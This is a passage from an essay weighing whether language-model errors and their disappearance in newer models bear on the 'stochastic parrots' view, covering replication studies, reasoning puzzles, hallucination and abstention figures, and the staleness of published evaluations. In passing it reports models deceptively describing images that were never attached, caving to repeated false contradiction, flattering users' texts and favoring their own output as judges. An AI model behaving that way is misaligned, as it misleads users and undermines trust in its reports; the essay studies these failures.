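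In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which is relevant to the player's point total. An approved clause was about unpaid days off in a month that the question didn't cover. GPT-4o handled approved clauses like this well, even though the same version had scored 63.1% on Apple's set.

If Apple's clauses were similar, many of the "wrong" answers were reasonable guesses about what the questioner wanted. That would be a problem for the stochastic parrots claim, since Bender and colleagues deny that a language model has any model of its reader's state of mind. A critic can answer that the models had only learned that school problems rarely include a number that isn't needed, and the results fit either explanation.

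The retest has weaknesses too. A language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have kept those that are easy for language models. A second model applied the same test and approved 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although accuracy didn't drop significantly on its selection either. Some of Apple's examples are also unambiguous. In one, the question is what a shopper should pay now for erasers, notebooks and paper, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Ambiguity therefore can't account for every mistake in the original test, but it probably accounts for much of the drop.

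### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), several of the same Apple researchers next tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing length, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, it takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. Adding disks makes the puzzle longer without changing its logic. A program checked every move the models made.

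The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. On the easiest puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium length. On the longest puzzles, all the models scored zero or close to it. As the puzzles approached the length at which the models failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left.

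The paper's critics replied within days. The most widely discussed reply, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was largely the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which Lawsen would have listed as first author if the rules had allowed it. It makes three main objections:

- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can do it, but the test marked the models wrong for failing.
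- Long answers run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the list for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and the list for 13 some 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Claude could produce. In a replication, one model described the pattern and broke off "to avoid making this too long".
- The models could state the solution more briefly. Asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens.

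The first objection is correct and invalidates the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. It doesn't affect the three-pair version, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that too, typically making an illegal move after about four legal ones, though it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is less common on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than length, as critics of language models would expect.

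The second objection could explain only some of the failures. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, far below the limit, and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. That could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a wrong move near the beginning. Claude made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but made a mistake within the first 50 moves with 12, although the method is the same.

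Random slips don't fully explain the pattern either. A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks without a mistake 97% of the time, and the 255 moves for 8 disks 77% of the time. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but with 8 or more, almost none of the solutions in its written reasoning were correct.

Writing a program is a fair test of whether a model knows the method, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the program may be familiar text. Lawsen also says there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues had given some models the method in the prompt, and those models still failed at about the same length. Both sides can therefore accept that the difficulty wasn't knowing the method. They disagree about whether reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps by hand, since a person without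 disks or a notepad would also lose track long before move 255.

These results concern models from early 2025 and the effect of difficulty, not wording. They show that a reasoning model could learn a procedure and still apply it inconsistently.

### How a high average can hide inconsistency

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions four times, and both average 97%. The first has a 3% chance of getting each question wrong. The second gets the same three questions wrong every time.

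The first model has about an 89% chance (0.97⁴) of answering a given question correctly all four times, while the second answers 97% of the questions correctly every time. If one success in four attempts is enough, the first model passes on practically every question, but the second still fails on 3% of them. The average doesn't show whether a model has every ability and sometimes slips, or lacks a few abilities altogether.

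*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes a stricter standard than average accuracy. The researchers corrected existing tests, ordered the math tests by difficulty from single sums to high school problems, and looked for the hardest test on which a model makes no mistakes.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured consistency in the models of late 2026. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, some of them about pictures. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's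 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 92.4%. All five succeeded at least once in every family, so they resemble the first model in the example above, which can answer everything but sometimes makes mistakes. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 points.

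These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures to look absurd, and drew their categories partly from mistakes people had shared on social media.

The gap of roughly ten points does not measure sensitivity to wording either, because a model can fail a family through an error on a variation or on a repeat of the same question. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture has made a visual error, which is little evidence that it handles language without regard to meaning. A critic could suggest that the model answers according to what such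 pictures usually show, but that needs a separate test.

In these results, the problem with text is much smaller than GSM-Symbolic seemed to reveal in 2024. The best models now answer easy questions correctly nearly every time, and most of their remaining mistakes are about images. They still fall short of the standard Mirzadeh and colleagues set for understanding a question, which is to get every version right.

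### The same question in other words

Research on rewording in the strict sense has mostly used smaller or older models. Długosz and colleagues cite studies in which changing the capitalization or separators in a prompt greatly altered a model's accuracy, apparently regardless of its size. In their own tests, Llama 3 8B became much less accurate and often gave no answer after they reworded the solutions in the examples. Communications of the ACM reports that switching the order of items in a query could produce a wildly wrong answer. In the same article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says "it works when it works" of this unevenness, which is known as "jagged intelligence".

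Wording can also affect which facts a model retrieves. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) gave eight small open models 1,500 factual questions, each worded in two ways. Each model answered between 1.5% and 20.9% of the questions correctly in both wordings. These figures don't isolate the effect of wording, because a small model will not know many of the answers however the question is worded.

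After a model had answered both versions of a question correctly, the researchers contradicted it and suggested a particular wrong answer, first plainly, then more insistently, and finally by appealing to an authority. The 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 gave in on 95.8% of the questions. When the researchers asked again, it answered correctly 8% of the time in the same conversation and 89% of the time in a new one.

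Those two follow-up questions were worded differently, so Dutta and colleagues ran a smaller test with identical wording. Llama answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation in its context, and in 42 of 46 when only the original question and a neutral reply came before the follow-up. The model's weights had not changed, so it still had the fact, but the text of the argument was keeping it from giving the right answer.

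When the researchers compared two wordings of the final question directly, Llama answered 24 of 47 correctly with the original wording and 29 of 47 with a new one, a small difference that could be chance. How they presented the wrong answer mattered more. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model accepted it 27 percentage points more often when the pressure came in successive messages than when it came all at once at the end.

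The large gap between the full and the neutral conversation was statistically significant only for Llama. Larger Qwen models resisted pressure better, with the 2-billion-weight model giving in on 90% of questions and the 9-billion-weight model on 55%. The study included none of the leading systems of 2026. People also give in to confident contradiction, and we don't usually conclude that they never knew the answer, although a critic can reasonably say that a speaker who knows a fact shouldn't lose it because somebody repeats a falsehood.

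### How consistent people are

Mirzadeh and colleagues assume that a pupil who understands a problem will solve every version of it, apart from occasional mistakes, which they believe are very rare on simple arithmetic with pen and paper. If people make these mistakes more often than that, a model that seems inconsistent compared with an ideal reasoner could still be about as consistent as a real person.

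On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The claim on the site that they outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out. The human average is a rough guide because the sample is small, and it measures accuracy rather than whether each person would give the same answer twice.

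*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how often nine models repeat their own survey answers with how often people repeat theirs, and counts a model as departing from human behavior if it repeats itself either more or less often than people do. This makes sense for a system meant to stand in for survey respondents, since people sometimes change their minds or misread a question. It doesn't excuse a model that gives two different answers to the same sum. But because people also change their answers, a changed answer alone can't distinguish a system that lacks understanding from a person who has it. To do that, the change has to result from something that a person who understood the question would ignore, such as the new names that changed Gemma's answers.

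## Which failures shrank and what made them shrink

Most of the experiments described so far tested models that developers have since replaced. Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on newer models and published the results in November 2026. The 20 models they tested came out between July 2024 and September 2026 and include large and small systems from eight developers.

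### Fifty findings on twenty models

For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the original setup on the newer models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They then compared the line's value on September 30, 2026 with the original result:

relative effect size = fitted effect in September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper.

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and 0 means it is gone. An effect can also reverse, as happened with the finding that models prefer AI-written research abstracts. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains.

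In Walters and Wilder's test, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated. If that percentage is the measure of the effect, the finding counts as expired once the trend line falls to 11%, even though about one citation in nine would still be fabricated. Stephen Turner, discussing Queen and Zou's results in the newsletter *Paired Ends*, notes that the best models' fabrication rate is now at or close to zero.

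Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had strengthened. Most had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication.

The findings that no longer hold are mostly about things models couldn't do. They include miscounting letters, getting arithmetic wrong in unfamiliar bases, fabricating citations and missing facts in the middle of a long prompt. They also include giving up a correct answer when challenged, though several of the small models in Dutta and colleagues' test still did that on most questions. The reversal curse, invented software packages, hallucinations in specialized fields and errors on questions that require combining two facts have lessened but still occur.

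The three effects that grew stronger are of a different kind. Models favor their own output when acting as judges, praise a text more if the user likes it, and pick some numbers more often than others when asked for random ones. The last effect would be natural in a system trained on human writing, since people have favorite numbers too.

The label "expired" is based on a line fitted to 20 models, so some individual models may still fail badly. The line also combines small and large models, so its slope depends partly on which models Queen and Zou chose.

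Focusing on widely cited findings probably makes errors in general seem to decline faster than they do. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), describes AI companies as "producing models that respond to observed problems". Companies are more likely to respond to a famous flaw than to one few people have noticed.

### The failures compared

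The table combines these verdicts with results from the preceding sections. "Expired" and "weakened" are Queen and Zou's terms, and the other entries in the same column come from separate tests. The last column is a judgment based on the experiments discussed below, because a trend over time doesn't establish causes.

| Failure | Early report | Early figure | Status in 2026 | Likely cause of the change |
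|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | Walters and Wilder, 2023 | 55% of GPT-3.5's citations | Expired; some models still do it often | Better recall, abstention, web search |
| Reversal curse | Berglund and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3 right on 0% to 0.1% of reversed questions | Weakened | More facts seen in both orders, written steps |
| Miscounted letters | Fu and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o wrong on 17% of words | Expired; small models still fail when they answer at once | Written steps |
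| Arithmetic in other bases | Wu and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 substantially worse than in base 10 | Expired | Written steps |
| Long multiplication | Dziri and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 right on 4% of four-digit problems | Leading models succeed with written steps or a program | Written steps, calculators |
| Distraction by irrelevant details | Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o down from 95.0% to 63.1% | No significant drop when the detail is truly irrelevant | Largely a better test |

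The irrelevant details differ from the other failures because much of the improvement came from a better test, on which even GPT-4o did well.

Answers that vary between versions of an easy question don't appear in the table because there is no early figure to compare with the results of "Humanity's First Exam".

### Scale

In 2020, OpenAI trained several sizes of GPT-3 on the same text, which isolates the effect of size. After seeing solved examples, the full model, with 175 billion weights, got every two-digit addition right, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got only about half right. Size made no such difference to reversal. Berglund and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, and all of them failed at it.

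This contrast makes sense because a larger network can store more rules of thumb for addition, but increasing its size doesn't make training reward it for predicting A from B. More training text could still help with real facts by including more of them in both orders.

Larger models also store more facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for three versions of its reasoning model, without web access, on SimpleQA, a test with short factual questions. The full version answered 55% correctly, the mini version 22% and the nano version 11%. But the full version also answered 40% incorrectly, compared with 26% for mini and 31% for nano, because the smaller models abstained on more than half of the questions. Larger models may therefore be more inclined to guess when they don't know the answer.

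### Reasoning training

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its written reasoning switched on and off. Because the weights were the same in both modes, the comparison isolates the effect of the written steps, which helped only on puzzles of medium length.

Comparing a model with reasoning switched on and off doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training either way. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, is a better comparison for letter counting. It got nearly every count right when Xu and Ma had it write out its reasoning, so much of the gain from reasoning training probably came from models writing out the steps without being asked.

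For harder tasks, reasoning training seems to matter more. In Hou and colleagues' keystroke test, DeepSeek-R1 usually succeeded where DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training, always failed. But R1 also wrote about a hundred times as many tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it succeeded because its steps were better or because it took more of them.

Written reasoning steps can't explain every recent improvement. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was particularly clear at very low reasoning settings, where neither model could reason much before answering. Testing on conversations that older models got wrong tends to favor a new model, but that doesn't explain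 why the advantage was larger with less reasoning.

### Search engines and calculators

The effect of a tool is easier to isolate, because a tester can run the same model with and without it. Rao and colleagues' program for testing web addresses removed nearly all the errors in capable models, as did Xu and Ma's use of Python for counting letters. The models' weights did not change, so the improvement came from the tool and the model's ability to use it.

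OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version and its predecessor, o3, with and without web browsing on three sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in both conditions, so search can't account for the difference, although it may have reduced both models' errors.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same release, covers prompts typical of real use. GPT-5's reasoning version got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3. It still made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with o3's 7.7, so it did not reduce errors just by claiming less. By these figures, wrong claims per response fell from roughly 1.1 to 0.3.

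A language model with web access did the grading. When people checked a sample of its judgments, they agreed with it only 75% of the time. OpenAI looked into the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to spot errors better than the people did.

### When newer models hallucinated more

Progress on guessing has been uneven. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and both invented facts about people more often than its older reasoning model, o1. In OpenAI's own tests with PersonQA, which asks about publicly available facts, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1 (OpenAI, 2025).

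The table gives these results and some for SimpleQA, including results for later models. OpenAI published the first two columns of figures as fractions. The last column is the remainder, which should consist mostly of abstentions.

| Test | Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
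| SimpleQA | o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 (reasoning) | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 22 | 26 | 52 |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. It found o3 more puzzling, since o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall and called for more research into the cause.

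The figures support that explanation and suggest that the extra claims were more often wrong than right. If the remainder is all abstentions, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1 did, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. One would expect this result if o3 had a lower confidence threshold for answering.

Both o1 and o3 had reasoning training, so this episode doesn't show that reasoning training itself makes models hallucinate, although critics sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The cause must be something that changed between the two models. OpenAI doesn't say what it was, but the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe is a plausible candidate.

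### Training to abstain

Comparing the two small models in the table, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, comes closest to isolating the effect of abstention. GPT-5 mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined to answer about half the questions. The two models may also differ in ways other than abstention. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment on Gemma isolated the effect better, because it changed whether the model answered without changing its stored knowledge.

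OpenAI also describes training the larger GPT-5 reasoning model to admit when it couldn't do a task. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as describing an image the user hadn't attached or searching with a broken browser, and rewarded it for admitting this. To test the training, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. GPT-5 answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3.

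A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the test described in the section on citations, contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics and combines knowledge and guessing into one index, in which a wrong answer cancels out a right one and an abstention counts as zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that doesn't use written reasoning, has the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the test, at 1%. It can achieve that rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong.

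By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43. This means it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 9%, so it guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

A model can also learn to guess less without answering fewer questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. By November, the rate had risen to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

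### General repairs and repairs for known questions

A developer can also make a failure disappear by training a model on the questions that made it famous. Researchers can isolate the effect of this kind of training by training a model on one set of problems and testing it on problems just outside that set. When Dziri and colleagues trained on multiplication, the results didn't carry over to larger numbers. When Xu and Ma trained a Llama model on single letters, it even became worse at counting all the letters in a word.

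Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to look for signs of memorization in its answers. They can start by comparing its accuracy on the famous question with its accuracy on less familiar questions of equal difficulty. In a hypothetical test, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly in 20 attempts out of 20, but is right only 60% of the time on other ten-letter words with a repeated letter. The model has probably memorized the answer for "strawberry", or at least been trained on that word, and it still can't count letters reliably in general.

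A stricter check is to change the question so that the memorized answer becomes wrong. The misspelling "strawbery" contains two r's, so a model that has only learned to output "three" will get it wrong. Wu and colleagues' sums in base 9 work the same way. Testers should also disable search and code, because otherwise they may be measuring the tool.

By these standards, the improvement in letter counting is fairly general in large reasoning models, which succeed on random words and on tasks such as rebuilding a text from keystrokes. The improvement in arithmetic is also general, as far as sums in unfamiliar bases can show. A correct answer to the Tom Cruise question is little evidence of general improvement, because the answer is now widely published. Only tests with unpublished or invented facts can show whether models have improved at such questions in general.

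Related failures should improve together if they share a cause and the fix is general. Fabricated citations and invented software packages are both plausible names for things that don't exist, yet the best models have improved far more on citations than on packages. Whatever reduced the fabricated citations apparently didn't give the models a general tendency to avoid names they can't recall.

Training GPT-5 to admit failure produced a similar pattern. The training covered missing images and broken search tools, and deception fell steeply on tests of both, from 61% to 11% for broken tools. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a public test with questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of those questions, only modestly more than o3's 44%. The two kinds of test measure different things, so the changes aren't strictly comparable, but the training clearly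 worked best on the situations it had covered.

Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing new questions after a model's training has ended. OpenAI did this for some of its tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respects restrictions, and the same approach would work for tests of letter counting or invented facts. The questions stay reliable only until they are published, because the next model may then be trained on them.

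### The age of the models in published studies

Developers can release newer models before researchers publish an evaluation, so even a new paper may describe an old system. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. For each one, she calculated the time from the release of the newest model tested to publication. The median was 474 days, or nearly 16 months.

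| Year of publication | Median age of newest model (days) | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to November 28) | 531 | 97.0% |

Slow peer review accounts for only part of the delay. Where journals gave the date they received a manuscript, the newest model in it was typically 299 days old by then, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after the release of a successor to their newest model, 80.6% had also reached the journal after that release. The median for preprints was much lower, at 218 days.

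Gabashvili's collection is not a random sample, and much of it, especially from the earlier years, comes from reviews of medical research. The release of a newer model also doesn't prove that a result has changed. Still, the typical model in these papers was about 15 months old at publication, and most of Queen and Zou's findings had faded within 15 months of publication. Since the first period ends at publication and the second starts there, a reader who relies on a journal article may be even further behind than either figure suggests.

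Researchers rarely repeat their tests on newer models. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 papers and other reports from the year to July 2026, chosen for variety. Only three clearly included a rerun of any test on a successor model. Only seven identified the exact model version tested, so other researchers might struggle to repeat the rest. Even a new paper may cover old models. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

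Turner gives the example of an April 2026 study in *PLOS One* in which doctoral students outperformed "generative AI" on life science questions. The AI was GPT-4o, released nearly two years earlier. Turner doesn't criticize the design, and the authors acknowledged the limitation, but a reader who saw only the general claim would think it described the models of 2026.

Iacono's remedy is mostly a change of grammar, reporting results in the past tense and naming the model and date. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true, while "large language models achieve 68%" can become false without anyone having made a mistake. He also argues that scores and statements about what AI can't do may go out of date with the next release, while an explanation of why models make a certain kind of error can last longer. GPT-4's scores in base 9, for example, are now mostly of historical interest.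 Berglund and colleagues' explanation of the reversal curse has held up better, because most leading chatbots still learn by predicting the next token from the ones before it.

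## What a vanished error and a surviving error each imply

Critics of language models cite the errors models make, and their opponents cite the same errors when newer models stop making them. Either result can be good evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the result was under each view before anyone ran the test.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader gives even odds to the parrot view and to a rival view on which language models have some grasp of meaning. She thinks a certain error has a 90% chance of appearing if the parrot view is right and a 60% chance if the rival is right. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) By Bayes' rule,

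new odds = old odds × P(result | parrot view) ÷ P(result | rival view).

If the model makes the error, the odds on the parrot view rise from even to 3:2 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), a probability of 60%. If it doesn't, they fall to 1:4 (0.1 ÷ 0.4), or 20%.

The error's absence counts for more here because the error was also more likely than not under the rival view. If an error had a 40% chance under the parrot view and a 10% chance under the rival, seeing it would raise the parrot view's probability from 50% to 80%, while its absence would lower it only to 40%. So an error is strong evidence for the parrot view only if it is unlikely under the rival, however silly it looks. Invented citations are weak evidence by this standard, since Kalai and colleagues' theorem also applies to a learner that understands what a birthday is.

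If seeing the error would make the reader more confident, not seeing it has to make her less confident. In the first case, she expects the error with a probability of 75%, the average of 90% and 60%. She therefore has a 75% chance of ending at 60% confidence and a 25% chance of ending at 20%. Weighted by those chances, the two results average to the 50% she started with.

If the developer trained the model on the test questions, the model would pass under either view, so its success would leave the probability of the parrot view at 50%. If there is only a 50% chance that this happened, the error had a 55% chance of vanishing under the parrot view (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) and a 70% chance under the rival (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4). Its disappearance then lowers the probability of the parrot view to 44%, rather than 20%. This is why testers use unfamiliar words and sums in base 9.

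If the parrot view makes no prediction about an error, the reader has no reason to expect the error more under one view than under the other, so neither its disappearance nor its survival gives her a reason to change her mind. A critic can say that the view never predicted errors, but then he can't use the errors of 2023 as evidence for it.

The effects of independent errors multiply. Four errors like the first would raise the probability of the parrot view to 84% if they all survived and lower it to less than half a percent if they all vanished. The real errors aren't independent, though. Writing out steps seems to have fixed both letter counting and arithmetic in other bases, so their disappearances together are little more evidence against the parrot view than one would be alone.

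### Seven claims under one label

The example treats the parrot view as a single claim, but *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven claims that people make under that name and gives each a mock medical verdict. The table's last column is a separate judgment about whether errors like those in the earlier sections can count for or against each claim.

| Name in the post | What it claims about language models | Post's verdict | Can errors test it? |
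|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only follow the recorded frequencies of token sequences | Dead | Yes |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent competence is brittle and collapses on unfamiliar material | Ill or dead | Yes |
| Frozen | They can't really update their beliefs | Dead | Partly |
| Unreasoning | They have the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Partly |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Ill | Hardly |
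| Social normative | They can't be answerable for what they say | Caged and unkillable | No |
| Spiritual | They lack some ingredient that no computation supplies | Unkillable | No |

The post borrows the researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for a group of people who share a slogan but mean different things by it. Someone who thinks the models are simple and someone who thinks nobody can hold the models responsible will both say "stochastic parrot". These two people would accept different evidence against it, and a critic who loses the argument about one meaning can switch to another without acknowledging it.

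One commenter on the post mostly accepted this list but objected to the first entry, the Markovian claim, which describes older programs that stored how often each token followed the few before it. The commenter saw no sign that the 2021 paper makes this claim about modern networks, since it describes "big steps" between those programs and modern networks. On the commenter's reading, the paper makes only the weaker claim that a pretrained model estimates how likely a token is in its context, which is true but no longer describes models with post-training.

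The commenter also thought the post had left out an important claim, that words have to connect with things outside language. This connection is usually called grounding, and it is the point of Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment.

The commenter's last distinction, between theories and rules, applies to every item on the list. The claim that "only speakers who share a social world can learn to use language" could be a theory about what researchers will find, in which case fluent chatbots are evidence against it. It could also be a rule for using the word "language", in which case nothing a chatbot does could refute it. The commenter suspected that skeptics had been moving from theories to rules as the models improved.

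### Which versions can lose

The Markovian claim has already been refuted. A table with a row for every sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 125 trillion rows, and most of those sequences would never occur in the training text. Such a table would have no data on a sum missing from that text, but GPT-3 usually got such sums right when the numbers had three digits.

Errors test the optimization-artifact claim best, because it predicts failure on unfamiliar material. The base 9 errors supported it in 2023, and their disappearance counts against it now. Marcus has also made a prediction that later results could count against. According to the post, he once put the chance that current approaches will fail to scale to human-level general intelligence at about 90%, based on the brittleness he had observed. He also holds a version of the unreasoning claim, since he thinks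 reasoning requires explicit operations on symbols.

Errors are evidence about the claim that language models don't reason only if reasoning means reaching answers in the right way across many unfamiliar cases. If reasoning means using a particular mechanism, a correct answer is little evidence that a model reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, and someone who thinks reasoning requires explicit rules can deny that this was reasoning. Resolving that dispute requires evidence from inside the models and some agreement on what to look for.

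The claim that models are frozen has a similar problem. Models have learned from examples in the prompt since GPT-3, and they can reverse an invented fact given there. A critic can answer that the weights stay the same and the model loses the fact when the conversation ends. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is about what counts as a belief.

A model isn't accountable for what it says, and eliminating its errors wouldn't change that. In the *Mata* case, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm, and nobody considered fining ChatGPT. The invented decision made the model's lack of accountability visible, but the lawyers would still have been answerable for the brief if all the citations had been genuine. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that withholding the role of a responsible speaker is a decision by society and doesn't show that a model can't reason. That seems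 right, though it won't persuade a critic who thinks responsibility is part of what it *means* to assert something.

Bender and Koller's predictions about grounding vary in how easily they could be refuted. They predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive test", which is hard to refute because if the system passes, someone can always say the test wasn't sensitive enough. They also gave two more definite examples. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without seeing what any program does, and then has to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabeled photos, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They say both tests are deliberately ridiculous, because the training data lack what the tasks need.

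Bender and Koller's argument is about models trained on text or code with no link to what it means, and no leading model of 2026 was trained that way. Developers train these models on pictures paired with text and on code paired with its results, so a chatbot that correctly counts the dogs in a photo is not a counterexample. Othello-GPT comes closer, since it was trained only on lists of moves and still developed a representation of the board. Bender and Koller could reply that the researchers supplied the link between that representation and an actual board.

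### A description or a forecast

When a prediction fails, critics often answer that they were describing how the models work and never said what the models couldn't do. Salvaggio makes this argument openly in an article on stochastic flocks, writing "The frame holds" of the 2021 description while granting that the models have improved.

Opponents suspect that the critics adopted this defence after the fact. The record partly supports the critics, because Bender and Koller had already written in 2020, before GPT-3 existed, that a rising score proves little. They limited their claim to systems trained only on form and said that the amount of text made no difference to their argument. They allowed that memorizing responses might bring "high scores in evaluations where perfection is not expected", and that BERT had probably learned something about meaning, though only an incomplete reflection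 of it.

But the same paper does make forecasts and use errors as evidence. It predicted that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", which was wrong within months. It also reports what GPT-2 wrote when asked how to fight off a bear with sticks. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was "#YouCanDoIt". The paper argues that the answers were useless because GPT-2 didn't know what the words meant. If useless answers are evidence that a model doesn't understand words, useful answers must be some evidence that it does.

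Bender and Koller's remarks on translation show how a claim can become impossible for any result to refute. At the time, some programs learned to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs ever matched those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A reader who accepts the second interpretation whenever a model succeeds holds a view that makes no prediction, like the person in the example. Today's chatbots don't settle the question, because their training text includes many translated documents.

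Salvaggio also predicts that hallucinations will persist, calling them "mathematically impossible to eliminate" and linking to "Why Language Models Hallucinate". But that paper's theorem covers only pretrained models, and a chatbot can learn to abstain. If the parrot description doesn't depend on error rates, he doesn't need this prediction and would do better without it.

The opponents have a consistency problem too. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges argues that the parrot claim no longer applies to current systems, is empirically false, and is true by definition. A claim that is true by definition can't be empirically false. These charges are consistent only if they apply to different versions of the claim, and each works best against one version.

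The first charge is against people who apply the 2020 argument to models trained with images, code tests and human ratings. Bender and Koller said that this kind of data could carry some meaning. The charge of falsehood concerns what a model trained on text can do. Bender and Koller wrote that the internal representations of neural networks were insufficient to build a coconut catapult correctly. Gyges answers that some text-only models can explain how to build a catapult, and describes an early GPT-4, supposedly trained only on text, that worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It put the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid so that the laptop would lie flat on them. The stacking problem is the better example because instructions for catapults are common online.

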